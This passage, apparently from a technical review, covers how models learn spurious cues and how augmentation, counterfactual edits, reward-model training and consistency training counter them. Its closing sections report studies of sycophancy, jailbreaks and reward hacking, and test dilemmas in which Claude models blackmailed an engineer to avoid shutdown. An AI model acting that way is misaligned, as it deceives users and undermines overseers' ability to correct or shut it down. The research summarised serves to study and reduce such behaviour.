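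| Training images | Looks like 6, labelled 6 | Looks like 9, labelled 9 | Looks like 8, labelled 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None turned | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A quarter of each digit turned | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| Half of each digit turned | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Half of the 6s turned, nothing else | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| The same, with three times as many 6s as 9s | 100% | 40% | 100% |

The first four rows assume equal numbers of 6s and 9s. If a quarter of the images are turned upside down, a model that picks the most common label for each shape still gets every upright digit right, though it is less confident about 6s and 9s. If half are turned, it can only guess between 6 and 9. A strong consistency penalty requires the same output for a 6 and its upside-down copy, so the model cannot separate 6s from 9s even if only a few images are turned.

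In the last two rows, the edit is applied only to 6s but harms performance on 9s. When 6s are common enough, the model classifies every 9 as a 6. A developer who checked only the edited class would miss this error.

### Classes that lose from augmentation

The same thing can happen with random cropping, one of the most common edits to training photographs. It cuts out a rectangle that may cover as little as 8 percent of the image and enlarges it. In experiments by Bouchacourt and colleagues, cropping raised a ResNet-18's average accuracy on ImageNet from 63.5 to 70.1 percent but lowered its accuracy on about 12 percent of the 1,000 classes, by as much as 22 points.

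Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, found similar drops in accuracy in a ResNet-50, averaged over 20 training runs. Cropping lowered accuracy on barn spiders from 68 to 46 percent. The harm carried over to a different task. When the researchers froze the network's features and reused them on wildlife photographs, accuracy on one class was 30 percent if the original training had used cropping and 70 percent if it had not.

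Their explanation is that if an edit changes the true label of some images and the model still fits all the edited copies perfectly, the model must have learned something false. A small crop may keep enough of one object to identify it but lose the defining part of another. This explanation can't be complete, because they saw similar class-level losses from weight decay, a penalty on large weights that doesn't alter the images.

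Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, found that ambiguous labels account for much of the apparent damage. ImageNet gives each photograph one label even when several would be reasonable. When the researchers rescored the predictions using labels that accept any plausible answer, the average drop for the 50 classes with the largest losses shrank from 5 points to 1. For barn spiders, the strongest cropping gave the best result.

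Some losses remained, many of them caused by overlap between classes. A tight crop of a car may show little except a wheel but keep the label "car", so the network learns to call wheels cars. Edits to one class therefore lower accuracy on another, as in the last two rows of the digit table.

This explains why the other classes still got worse when Balestriero and colleagues augmented only the classes that benefited. Kirichenko and colleagues instead looked for classes, such as "car", that the network wrongly predicted more often as cropping became stronger, and adjusted the cropping for those. This raised accuracy on the affected group of classes by 2.5 percent. Another option is to change the label along with the image. MixUp, for example, blends two photographs and their labels in the same proportions.

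Random edits can also strengthen a spurious cue. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* compared several augmentations and found that random erasing, which covers random patches of the image, produced the best representation of the spurious feature. A patch can hide a small bird completely while leaving most of the lake visible. If the image keeps the label "waterbird", the network can learn that label only from the lake.

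### Newer pretrained models

Most of these experiments used small networks or networks trained only on ImageNet, and the most recent dates from 2024. Two 2026 studies discussed earlier suggest that related problems persist. The vision-language models that Saxena and colleagues tested were sensitive to some changes of geometry, despite training on huge collections of photographs. In Alavi's experiments with a pretrained network, a consistency penalty made false accepts more harmful, as the digit calculation predicts.

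Neither study repeated the older tests, so neither shows how large the effects are now. The class-level harm already differed greatly between architectures in 2022. Balestriero and colleagues found in a statistical test that cropping failed to improve 4.5 percent of ImageNet classes for a ResNet-50, 1.0 percent for a small vision transformer, and 0.1 percent for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design.

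## Editing text to change or keep the label

The image edits described so far mostly keep the label and change the cue. With text, the reverse is often easier. Changing a few words can turn a favourable film review into an unfavourable one without altering the genre, the plot summary or the writer's habits. The original and the edited copy then have different labels but share nearly all their cues, so a classifier can't use those shared cues to tell them apart.

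In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) named this kind of training set "counterfactually augmented data". They paid crowd workers to revise about 2,500 film reviews so that the opposite label applied, the text stayed coherent and nothing changed unnecessarily. In one negative review, the worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8.

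The table shows percent accuracy for a simple classifier based on word frequencies and for the language model BERT.

| Training reviews | Word frequencies: original reviews | Word frequencies: revised reviews | BERT: original reviews | BERT: revised reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 3,400, half of each | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
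| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

The word-frequency classifier had learned from the original reviews to associate "romantic" with positive reviews and "horror" with negative ones. Workers had no reason to change such words, so in the revised reviews "horror" tends to appear with the positive label. In the combined set the two associations cancel. Compared with training on the same number of original reviews, training on the combined set lowered both classifiers' scores on original reviews by less than two points and raised their scores on revised reviews by 33 and 9 points.

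The revised test reviews came from the same editing process as the training reviews, so tests on other sources are more informative. BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0 to 85.1 percent on Amazon reviews, from 79.3 to 82.9 on Twitter posts and from 85.3 to 89.4 on Yelp reviews. Training on the combined set gave better results in 14 of 15 comparisons across five kinds of classifier and these three sources.

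These gains also ease the concern that the model relied on traces of editing, which would not have helped it on Amazon or Yelp. BERT could tell revised reviews from original ones 77 percent of the time, so it could in principle have associated "horror" with one label in originals and the opposite label in revisions, much as an image classifier can combine a background with traces of inpainting.

### What the editor has to know

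Rewriting a review in more formal language while keeping its label teaches a model to ignore only formality, so with this kind of edit the developer has to think of every cue the model should ignore. An edit that flips the label discourages the model from relying on any cue the editor leaves unchanged, including cues nobody has noticed.

In the earlier linear example, suppose every original gets one copy with the core feature and label reversed and the cue unchanged. The cue agrees with the label in the original and disagrees with it in the copy, so *r*, the average of s·y, is zero and the model gives the cue no weight. Redrawing the cue had the same effect only when it was applied to every training example, whereas here half of the examples are unchanged originals.

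The drawback is that the developer now has to cover every core feature instead of every cue. Joshi and He illustrate this with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a premise implies a hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). In their example, the premise is that a lady's two children are eating a pizza, and the hypothesis is that the two children are eating something. An editor can flip the label by changing "eating" to "drinking". A classifier trained only on edits like this can succeed by using only the verb, and may fail when an editor changes "two" to "three" instead.

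In their linear model, the core features come in two groups, and the edits reverse only the first. The second group points to the correct label in each original and the wrong one in its edited copy, just as a spurious cue does. Least squares therefore gives both the unedited core features and the cue zero weight.

Whether incomplete edits are worse than none depends on how much of the core they reach. In Joshi and He's setup, every feature has unit variance around its class mean, and the mean vectors of the core features and of the cues each have length 1. Let *a* be the squared length of the edited part of the core's mean, so *a* = 1 when the edits reach the whole core. They measure error as the average squared difference from the ideal invariant model's output, on test data where the cue is unrelated to the label. According to their proposition, incomplete edits do worse than none if *a*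 is below (1 + √13)/6, about 0.768.

The assumptions as stated seem to give a lower threshold. Working them through, the error is 1/6 without edits and (1 − a)/(2(1 + a)) with incomplete ones, and the two are equal at *a* = 0.5. Accuracy crosses over at the same point:

| Part of the core edited (*a*) | Accuracy, cue unrelated to label | Accuracy, cue reversed |
|---|---|---|
| No edits | 76% | 50% |
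| 0.25 | 69% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 76% |
| 0.75 | 81% | 81% |
| 1 | 84% | 84% |

Edits that reach only a small part of the core do harm under either threshold, but the last column shows that the harm depends on the test. When the cue is misleading, editing even a quarter of the core works better than making no edits, because a model trained without edits performs at chance.

### Training on one type of edit and testing on another

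Kaushik and colleagues had also collected edits to SNLI, a standard set of inference pairs. Joshi and He sorted these edits by type and trained the language model RoBERTa on 700 original pairs plus 700 edits of a single type. They trained the baseline on 1,400 unedited pairs. "Replace words" edits swap a few words for others of the same part of speech. "Resemantic" edits replace a short phrase without changing the structure of the rest of the sentence. The table gives percent accuracy averaged over five runs.

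| Training data | Replace words | Insert | Resemantic | Change a quantity | Negation | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Replace words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insert | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Resemantic | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on insertions gave the best score on insertions but lowered scores by 7 points on replaced words and 14 on negation. Training on replaced words did worse than the baseline on every type except replaced words. Some of these averages are uncertain, with standard deviations of up to 5 points, but the pattern matches the linear argument.

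Resemantic edits, which replace a phrase, were the exception. Training on them beat the baseline on replaced words, insertions and deletions, but not on resemantic edits themselves. Joshi and He attribute the gains to the breadth of the category, since replacing a phrase can include replacing a word.

The damage was much smaller on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Training on replaced words raised accuracy on all five types tested, including quantities (from 61.0 to 70.8 percent). Only training on negation edits lowered accuracy below the baseline on any type, and the drop was slight. Edited questions made up 7 percent of the BoolQ training set, compared with half for SNLI, so the model could still learn the features that the edits missed from the original questions. But the tasks also differ in other ways, and no experiment varied only the proportion of edited examples.

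Joshi and He added one type of edit at a time while keeping the training set at 1,400 examples. Accuracy on MNLI, an inference dataset with more varied sources, rose with the number of types. Since the amount of data didn't change, the gain likely came from the variety of edits.

Crowd workers' edits also strengthened a pattern in the data. Contradictions were already the most common class among SNLI pairs with a negation word such as "not" in the hypothesis, and the edits made them more common. Models trained with the edits relied more on negation to predict contradiction. On MNLI pairs that contain a negation but are not contradictions, accuracy was 55.7 percent with the edits and 63.3 percent without them. On a test that adds the irrelevant phrase "and false is not true" to each hypothesis, accuracy was 49.6 percent with the edits and 57.5 percent without them.

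The edited data were also more skewed towards entailment among pairs whose hypothesis mostly repeats words from the premise. The evidence that this skew harmed the models is weaker, because models trained with and without edits both scored below 10 percent on the relevant test pairs, which leaves little room to detect a difference.

### Why other studies disagree

*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) also found that the edits could make models less robust to challenge examples. This conflicts less with the original results than it seems to, because the improvements Kaushik and colleagues reported on other sources were for reviews. Their evidence for inference came from revised pairs. At equal data size, BERT's accuracy rose from 55.4 to 67.1 percent on these pairs but fell from 77.8 to 73.5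 percent on ordinary ones.

The inference edits removed one known shortcut, predicting the label from the hypothesis alone. Workers revised the premise in some pairs and kept the hypothesis, so the same hypothesis appeared with different labels. A small network given only the hypothesis reached 60.2 percent accuracy after training on 8,300 original pairs and 44.0 percent after training on a same-sized mixture of original and edited pairs. Removing the shortcut was evidently not enough to make models better at inference in general.

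Joshi and He add two explanations. The first is the amount of data. On MNLI, edited SNLI pairs beat unedited ones only with fewer than about 2,000 training examples. Additional unedited examples bring new core features, whereas workers may keep making the same few kinds of edit. The second is pretraining. BERT did about equally well with edited and unedited data (60.2 and 59.7 percent), but RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text, did worse with edited data (70.0 against 73.8 percent). A stronger model can already use features that appear rarely in the unedited data, and narrow edits may reduce its use of them.

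Joshi and He also cite two findings on cost. Khashabi and colleagues (2020) found that edited questions help question answering only if they are much cheaper to produce than new ones, and Bowman and colleagues (2020) reported that the cost per example is about the same. In the method's defence, Joshi and He cite a 2021 experiment by Kaushik and colleagues in which adding noise to the words that editors had changed hurt performance more than adding noise elsewhere. This suggests that editors find some core features, but not all of them.

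### Twelve ways to rewrite without changing the answer

Alavi tested label-keeping edits on the same task. A language model rewrote MNLI pairs in twelve ways. It increased or reduced word overlap or negation, lengthened or shortened the hypothesis, and added distractions. It also changed names, demographic terms, word order, style and formatting. A separate inference model rejected rewrites that seemed to change the label.

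The main test was HANS, which checks whether a model assumes that shared words imply entailment. For example, "the gull chased the duck" does not imply "the duck chased the gull", although the words are identical. Half of the HANS pairs are entailments, so guessing scores 50 percent. The table gives BERT's results in percent, averaged over three runs. "Predictions changed" is how often a label-keeping rewrite changed the model's answer.

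| Training | MNLI | HANS | HANS, pairs without entailment | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.6 | 59.0 | 20.0 | 10.9 |
| All twelve, with consistency penalty, 4,000 steps | 84.6 | 59.4 | 20.1 | 8.8 |
| All twelve, with consistency penalty, 12,000 steps | 84.5 | 63.3 | 28.5 | 8.6 |
| All twelve, augmentation only, 12,000 steps | 84.5 | 64.7 | 31.7 | 8.8 |
| Rewrites suggested by the model's mistakes, 12,000 steps | 84.5 | 62.8 | 26.9 | 10.8 |
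| Method told about word overlap in advance | 83.3 | 69.8 | 58.5 | 11.8 |

Using all twelve families matched or beat every method of choosing among them, though the differences are small and Alavi counts the comparison with mistake-driven selection as a tie. The extra work of selecting therefore brought no benefit. The search for cues mostly confirmed differences of style and never identified word overlap, the cue that HANS tests. One selection method began with a single family, longer hypotheses. Its HANS score fell to 56.6 percent, then recovered to 62.3 percent as it added others. Partial coverage posed the same hazard with images.

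The second row shows that after 4,000 steps the model had become more stable under rewriting but was hardly better on HANS, so measuring invariance on the training edits can be misleading. The later gain may be partly due to longer training, since the comparison includes no model trained for the same additional steps on unedited pairs.

Even the best of these models got fewer than a third of the non-entailment pairs right. At most 2.1 percent of accepted rewrites had the kind of hypothesis HANS requires, one that takes all its words from the premise but does not follow from it. The method that used knowledge of the overlap cue did far better. Stronger classifiers started higher and gained less, with DeBERTa rising from 77.3 to 79.3 percent. The language model that wrote the edits scored 82.2 percent on HANS with no training on the task.

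### Edits written by language models

Kaushik and colleagues paid 65 cents for each revision, and revising a review took about five minutes. Language models can make the edits instead, but they often fail to flip the label. *People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) compared human edits with edits from three models on two tasks, detecting sexism and detecting hate speech. The model Polyjuice edited "I do not like female engineering teachers" by replacing "engineering" with "managers", which leaves the sentence sexist. A classifier trained on that copy with the label "not sexist" would learn the opposite of what the developer wanted.

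With equal amounts of training data, training on human edits gave the best results for detecting hate speech in data from other sources, and training on ChatGPT's edits came close. For sexism, a mixture of human and automated edits did best among the trained classifiers. Sen and colleagues left edits that failed to change the label in the training data to see how automation would work without human checks, and they recommend checking the labels.

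Requiring the smallest possible edit may limit how varied the edits are. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, let a model make larger changes to film reviews, and in some settings the model's edits were better training data than human ones. However, larger edits are more likely to disturb the cues that were supposed to stay fixed.

In more recent work, edits still often failed to change the label. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, asked three open models to edit text in six languages. The edits changed a classifier's prediction in 73 to 92 percent of cases for topic classification, but in only 34 to 51 percent for inference. A changed prediction doesn't guarantee that the correct label changed, and in topic classification the correct label often stayed the same. When training covered all six languages, the edits raised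 inference accuracy by 1.2 to 2.4 points in English and lowered it by 1.3 to 3.8 points in Swahili.

Repeated attempts can help a language model change the label. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) gives the model feedback after each attempt, including the classifier's confidence and the words that influenced it most, and reports that training on the resulting edits substantially improves accuracy and robustness. *SALAD* (2025) instead points the language model to words of the grammatical types that matter most for the label. For natural language inference, it only changes entailments to contradictions and contradictions to entailments. Both methods direct edits towards what a classifier already uses, which should flip the label more often but could leave other core features unedited.

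It is unclear whether language models write more varied edits than people. When two workers revised the same review, the positions they changed overlapped by only about 26 percent on average, but they may still have made the same kinds of edit. The models in the six-language study often just added a word such as "not", and they changed similar words in English, German and Spanish. Such edits could strengthen the link between negation and contradiction, which crowd workers had already strengthened. Joshi and He propose hiding a different part of each sentence, having a model fill the gap, and asking people to label the result. This would force some variety in the edits, and the labelers would catch any that failed to flip the answer.

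## Training reward models and language models to ignore cues

Chatbots also learn from data that contain spurious cues. Developers often train a language model to produce answers that score well with a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people will prefer. If the preferred answers in the reward model's training data tend to be longer, more polished or more flattering, the reward model may score those features instead of accuracy, and the language model will learn to produce them. Prompts can also contain cues, such as a user's stated opinion, which the model may simply agree with. None of these cues occupies a region that a developer could mask, so they require a different kind of edit.

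### Pairs that differ in quality and pairs that tie

A reward model gives a score R(Q, A) to answer A for question Q. The usual training method treats the probability that people prefer A₁ to A₂ as σ(R(Q, A₁) − R(Q, A₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called Crome, which adds two kinds of artificial pair to the human preferences.

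For a quality pair, a language model lists the attributes that make an answer to the question good, such as factual accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of these attributes. The rewrite is meant to change nothing else. The question stays the same, and the better version is labeled as preferred. Like a label-flipping edit, this discourages reliance on any cue that the rewrite leaves unchanged.

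A tie pair keeps both answers unchanged but replaces the original question with an unrelated one. For example, a long and a short answer about volcanoes might be paired with a question about income tax. Neither answers the question, so the reward model should score them equally despite their different lengths. This lets developers train against spurious cues without listing them.

Training minimises

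Σ −log σ(R(Q, A_better) − R(Q, A_worse)) + λ Σ −½[log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

where d is the difference in score within a tie pair. The second sum is smallest when every d is zero, and Srivastava and colleagues set λ to 1. (Their printed formula has an extra minus sign, which would reward unequal scores.)

The tie pairs have a weakness similar to that of grey backgrounds. A reward model could learn to recognise irrelevant answers, give them all the same score and still favour the longer of two relevant ones. The quality pairs don't necessarily prevent this, because a more thorough answer is often longer too.

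The method nevertheless did well on RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can pick the better of two answers. The table gives percent accuracy for a model built on Gemma-2-9B that compares pairs of answers directly. RRM, an earlier method, adds comparisons unrelated to the question.

| Training | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2 | 97.9 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 |
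| RRM | 82.5 | 97.1 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 |
| Crome | 87.8 | 97.5 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Crome had higher average accuracy than RRM in all six comparisons, which covered three base models and two types of reward model, by 1.1 to 5.5 points. But it did worse than RRM on hard chat questions in three of the six.

The reWordBench test measures invariance more directly by applying 23 changes that should not affect which answer is better, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant code. Crome was the most accurate on 21 of them, although its training included none of these changes. But its accuracy fell by 19.8 percent relative to the unaltered benchmark, compared with 21.5 percent for RRM, so much of its lead seems to come from ranking the unaltered answers better.

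The tie pairs that worked best on RewardBench were made by swapping the question. On reWordBench, the best pairs were made by rewriting the worse answer to match the content of the better one while keeping its original style. Simply paraphrasing an answer is riskier because the paraphrase may also change the content. *DynaCF* (2026) alters surface cues with fixed rules and simple substitutions instead of rewriting freely. This should produce fewer false accepts, but it covers only the cues that someone has written a rule for.

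### Rewriting twice

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) prompted GPT-4o to change only one attribute of a text, but the model usually corrected the spelling too. Comparing the original with the rewrite therefore measures the combined effect of both changes.

Their solution is to rewrite the text a second time to restore the original attribute, and then compare the two rewrites. For an answer that has the attribute, the estimated effect is

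R(attribute removed, then restored) − R(attribute removed)

Both versions now have corrected spelling, so it no longer affects the difference.

In a test on film reviews, researchers measured the effect of starting a review with a vowel, an attribute that should not matter. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. It scored −5.6 when rewritten to start with a consonant, and still −5.6 when that version was rewritten to start with a vowel. Comparing the original with the first rewrite (the single-rewrite estimate) would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points, but comparing the two rewrites (the double-rewrite estimate) correctly gives an effect of zero. As the researchers added more typos, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

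The proof that this works assumes that the accidental changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score adds to that of the attribute. Length may violate the first assumption. If shortening an answer deletes a fact and lengthening it again adds only padding, the two rewrites can still be compared. But lengthening an originally short answer may add real information that shortening it again removes.

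If a rewrite changes the intended cue but also corrects spelling mistakes, labeling the original and the rewrite as a tie teaches the reward model to ignore spelling mistakes as well as the cue. Pairing the rewrite with a second rewrite that restores the cue might avoid this, but Reber and colleagues used such pairs only to measure reward models, not to train them.

Across several leading reward models, simple comparisons of long and short answers suggested a much larger effect of length than double rewriting did. The paper concludes that the well-known preference for long answers may be mainly an artefact of how people measure it. One model designed to reduce that preference had improved less than it seemed, and may have started to penalise complexity.

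Their argument also applies to *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), which separates a network's causal and non-causal features instead of relying on edited answers. Its average reward barely changed with answer length, and the standard deviation across length groups was 0.03. This is encouraging, but length could still affect the reward if the longer answers also differed in quality, because the two effects could cancel out in the average.

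A conflict test avoids some of this ambiguity. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) added a sycophantic phrase to part of a preference dataset and then tested reward models on answers that were flattering but wrong. Ordinary training left the models vulnerable to the phrase, particularly when much of the data contained it.

### Answering as if the cue were absent

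Language models often adopt a user's view even when it is wrong, a tendency known as sycophancy. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, reduce it as follows:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question without any cue. In half of the examples, it also writes out its reasoning.
2. A program adds a sentence to the question in which the user suggests a randomly chosen option.
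3. The model trains to give its original answer to the new prompt.

The question and options stay fixed and only the user's suggestion changes, so the model learns to respond as if the user had expressed no opinion. If y is the model's answer to the prompt without the suggestion, training minimises −log p(y | prompt with suggestion). This doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but it preserves the model's mistakes.

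Choosing the suggested option at random, like drawing a background from a random class, helps prevent the model from learning a new shortcut. If the user always suggested a wrong option, the model could learn to avoid whatever the user suggested, much as the network trained on Mixed-Next learned to rely on mismatched backgrounds.

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10,000 such examples and tested it on new questions with nine kinds of cue, only one of which had appeared in training. For most cues, the table shows how many percentage points more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the cue pointed to it. For "Are you sure?" and answer order, it shows how often the model changed its answer. As a control, they trained the model on its own answers to prompts without cues.

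| Cue | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Wrong answer already given in the chat | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Wrongly labelled example | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Black square beside the answer | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Misleading outcomes in betting examples | 34 | 33 | 25 |
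| Irrelevant fact about an option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Order of two answers | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight untrained cues | 43 | 38 | 27 |

Training on one cue reduced the influence of the other eight by 37 percent on average. This is some of the best evidence that models can learn to ignore changes that were not in their training data. The black square is a striking case because it looks nothing like a user's opinion. But the control accounts for 5 of the 16 points gained, so part of the improvement came from further training on the model's own answers.

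Variety in the training edits, which used many paraphrases of the suggestion and put it in different places, contributed to this transfer. With only one version of the suggestion, the average influence of the untrained cues fell by 20 percent instead of 37.

Consistency training did not transfer to the order of two answers, which mattered as much as it did in the control. Order adds no text for the model to ignore, and any prompt with two answers must present them in some order. The training also did not make answers more stable when the question was paraphrased. Accuracy on tasks that required the model to repeat a user's mistake fell from 52.4 to 45.0 percent, which suggests that the model had started to ignore some things it should have followed.

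### Matching answers or matching activations

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared this method with one that matches the model's internal activations. Let h(t, l) be the activations at word-piece t and layer l, and let h₀ be those of the original model on the clean prompt. Their method minimises the average of

‖h(t, l; prompt with cue) − h₀(t, l; clean prompt)‖²

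over all layers and over the text that follows the cue. That text is identical in both prompts, so the model learns to process it as if the cue had not come before it.

Before training, they checked that this could work by copying activations from the clean prompt into Gemma 2 2B while it processed the prompt with a cue. This raised the share of questions on which the model resisted a wrong suggestion from 49 to 86 percent.

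Both methods reduced sycophancy about equally. They differed more on jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in text such as role-play instructions so that the model answers instead of refusing. The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged over two tests in each column.

| Training target | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless but suspicious-looking requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 5.7% | 75.5% |
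| Activations | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

Matching answers stopped far more jailbreaks than matching activations did, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests. In a separate check on Gemma 3 4B, matching answers moved the two prompts' activations further apart, and matching activations barely reduced the answer-matching loss. Two methods can therefore make a model similarly resistant to a cue in different ways.

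In the sycophancy experiment, the user's suggestion was wrong in every training example and every test, so a model that had learned to reject suggestions would do as well as one that had learned to ignore them. Chua and colleagues' training avoided this weakness.

Transfer between problems also depends on what the training matches. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that matching answers on jailbreaks also reduced sycophancy. Training on sycophancy made a model more resistant to jailbreaks when they matched activity inside its MLP layers, which process each position separately. On a held-out sycophancy test, matching MLP activity left 19 percent of the original bias, while matching attention (how much each position draws on the others) left about 2 percent.

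### Correct suggestions and moved cues

In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with four methods on the same questions. Three matched answers, activations or attention. The fourth, from *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), rewarded a model for choosing the suggested option about as often with the suggestion as without it.

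All four methods made the models follow wrong suggestions less often, but they reduced how often the models followed correct suggestions by about as much. Gupta and colleagues took questions that a model got wrong without help and suggested either the right answer or a different wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of suggestion more than half the time. After training, they followed both far less often. The drop for correct suggestions ranged from 2 percentage points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones.

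The training encourages this, since a model that ignores the suggestion satisfies all these objectives. Whether it is a fault depends on how the model is used. Ignoring a randomly generated suggestion does no harm, but a pharmacist who questions a dose may know something the model doesn't. Gupta and colleagues tried training targets that accounted for whether the suggestion was correct, but these mostly weakened resistance to wrong suggestions as well. They consider a reinforcement-learning method by Qian Wang and others (2026) more promising. It uses suggestions that are right half the time, rewards correct answers, and preserves performance when the suggestion is right.

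The position of the cue also mattered. In training, the suggestion always came before the question. On test prompts with the same order, each method removed at least 80 percent of the models' tendency to follow wrong suggestions. When the suggestion came after the answer options, matching activations or attention removed only 14 to 28 percent. Varying the position during training made answer matching work for suggestions at the end of the prompt too, but on Llama it halved the benefit for suggestions at the beginning.

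Training worked less well on five untrained kinds of cue than on the trained one, and on Llama, matching answers barely affected the untrained kinds. These results are much less encouraging than Chua and colleagues'. Gupta and colleagues used smaller models, about 1,200 questions instead of 10,000, a fixed cue position and answers without written reasoning. No experiment has tested these differences separately, so we can't assume that the 37 percent reduction in GPT-3.5 is typical.

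The training also left the mechanism behind the cue in place. In these models, a few attention heads (components that move information between positions) carry the suggestion to the answer. Resetting these heads to their values on the clean prompt corrected 60 to 91 percent of the remaining errors caused by cues, compared with at most 12 percent for random heads in the same layers.

Consistency training can also reinforce a fault the model already has. According to *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), the same methods that reliably reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its scoring, made sycophancy worse. The sycophantic models behaved more consistently to begin with, so rewarding consistency favoured that behaviour.

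### A label that triggers a web search

A cue can also influence the steps a model takes to reach an answer. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 factual questions, which benefit from a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from running code. They added a cue to the factual questions, such as a label that looked like a reference to a web index. They then added the same cue to mathematics problems without otherwise changing them.

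With the web-index label, the model searched the web on 40.1 percent of simple mathematics problems, compared with 0.9 percent without it. Checking only the final answers can miss this behavior, because a model can ignore a useless search result and still answer correctly.

The next table shows how the habit depended on the training data for a different cue, an instruction on how to format the answer. The first column gives the share of training examples containing the cue that were paired with the search tool. The other columns give the number of percentage points the cue added to the search rate on two sets of mathematics problems.

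| Training examples that fit the pattern | Harder problems | Simpler problems |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The habit appeared at 80 percent but not at 70. If a threshold like this holds generally, developers could prevent a shortcut without fully decorrelating the cue. But the table covers only one cue, with one training run of 30 steps per row, and longer training might produce the habit at lower percentages. In Park and colleagues' image experiments, networks trained from scratch still relied heavily on a texture that indicated the correct answer 75 percent of the time.

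The habit also formed only for a tool that the model had learned to use well. The model's accuracy rose during training on factual questions but hardly changed on mathematics, and cues attached to the mathematics problems did not produce a comparable habit of running code. The cue's meaning mattered too, since attaching labels that suggested programming to factual questions raised the search rate on mathematics by at most 3.5 points.

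Yang and colleagues removed the habit without editing the cue. Another language model judged whether each tool call was necessary, and each unnecessary call cost half a point:

total reward = 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0, minus 0.5 × number of unnecessary calls

The cue still appeared on every factual question in training, but the search rate on mathematics problems fell to 0.3 percent or less, with or without the cue. As with label-flipping edits, the developer doesn't need to know the cue but does need a reliable judgement about the core feature, which here is whether the task requires the tool. The published tests of this reward use only mathematics problems, so a model could pass by never searching on mathematics. A harder test would put the cue on factual questions that the model can sometimes answer from memory.

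### Training on cases that resemble the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem of generalisation at the AI company Anthropic. Some Claude models had behaved badly when tested on fictional dilemmas, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well reduced the rate of bad behaviour on the test only from 22 to 15 percent. When the example responses also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with more of this data it fell to about 1 percent.

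Training on these test-like dilemmas did not reduce bad behaviour in separate automated audits. Training worked better with a different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, with no opportunity to misbehave itself. About 3 million tokens of this data matched the test results from 85 million tokens of the test-like dilemmas, and the resulting model had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour in an audit.

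These experiments did not use counterfactual pairs, but they are relevant to the choice of edits because they measure improvement on the training scenarios separately from improvement elsewhere. A model trained on scenarios like those in the test may learn to behave well only in such scenarios, just as a classifier trained on grey backgrounds may learn to ignore the background only when it is grey. Either this narrow change or a broader one could raise the score on similar cases, so the separate audits help tell them apart.

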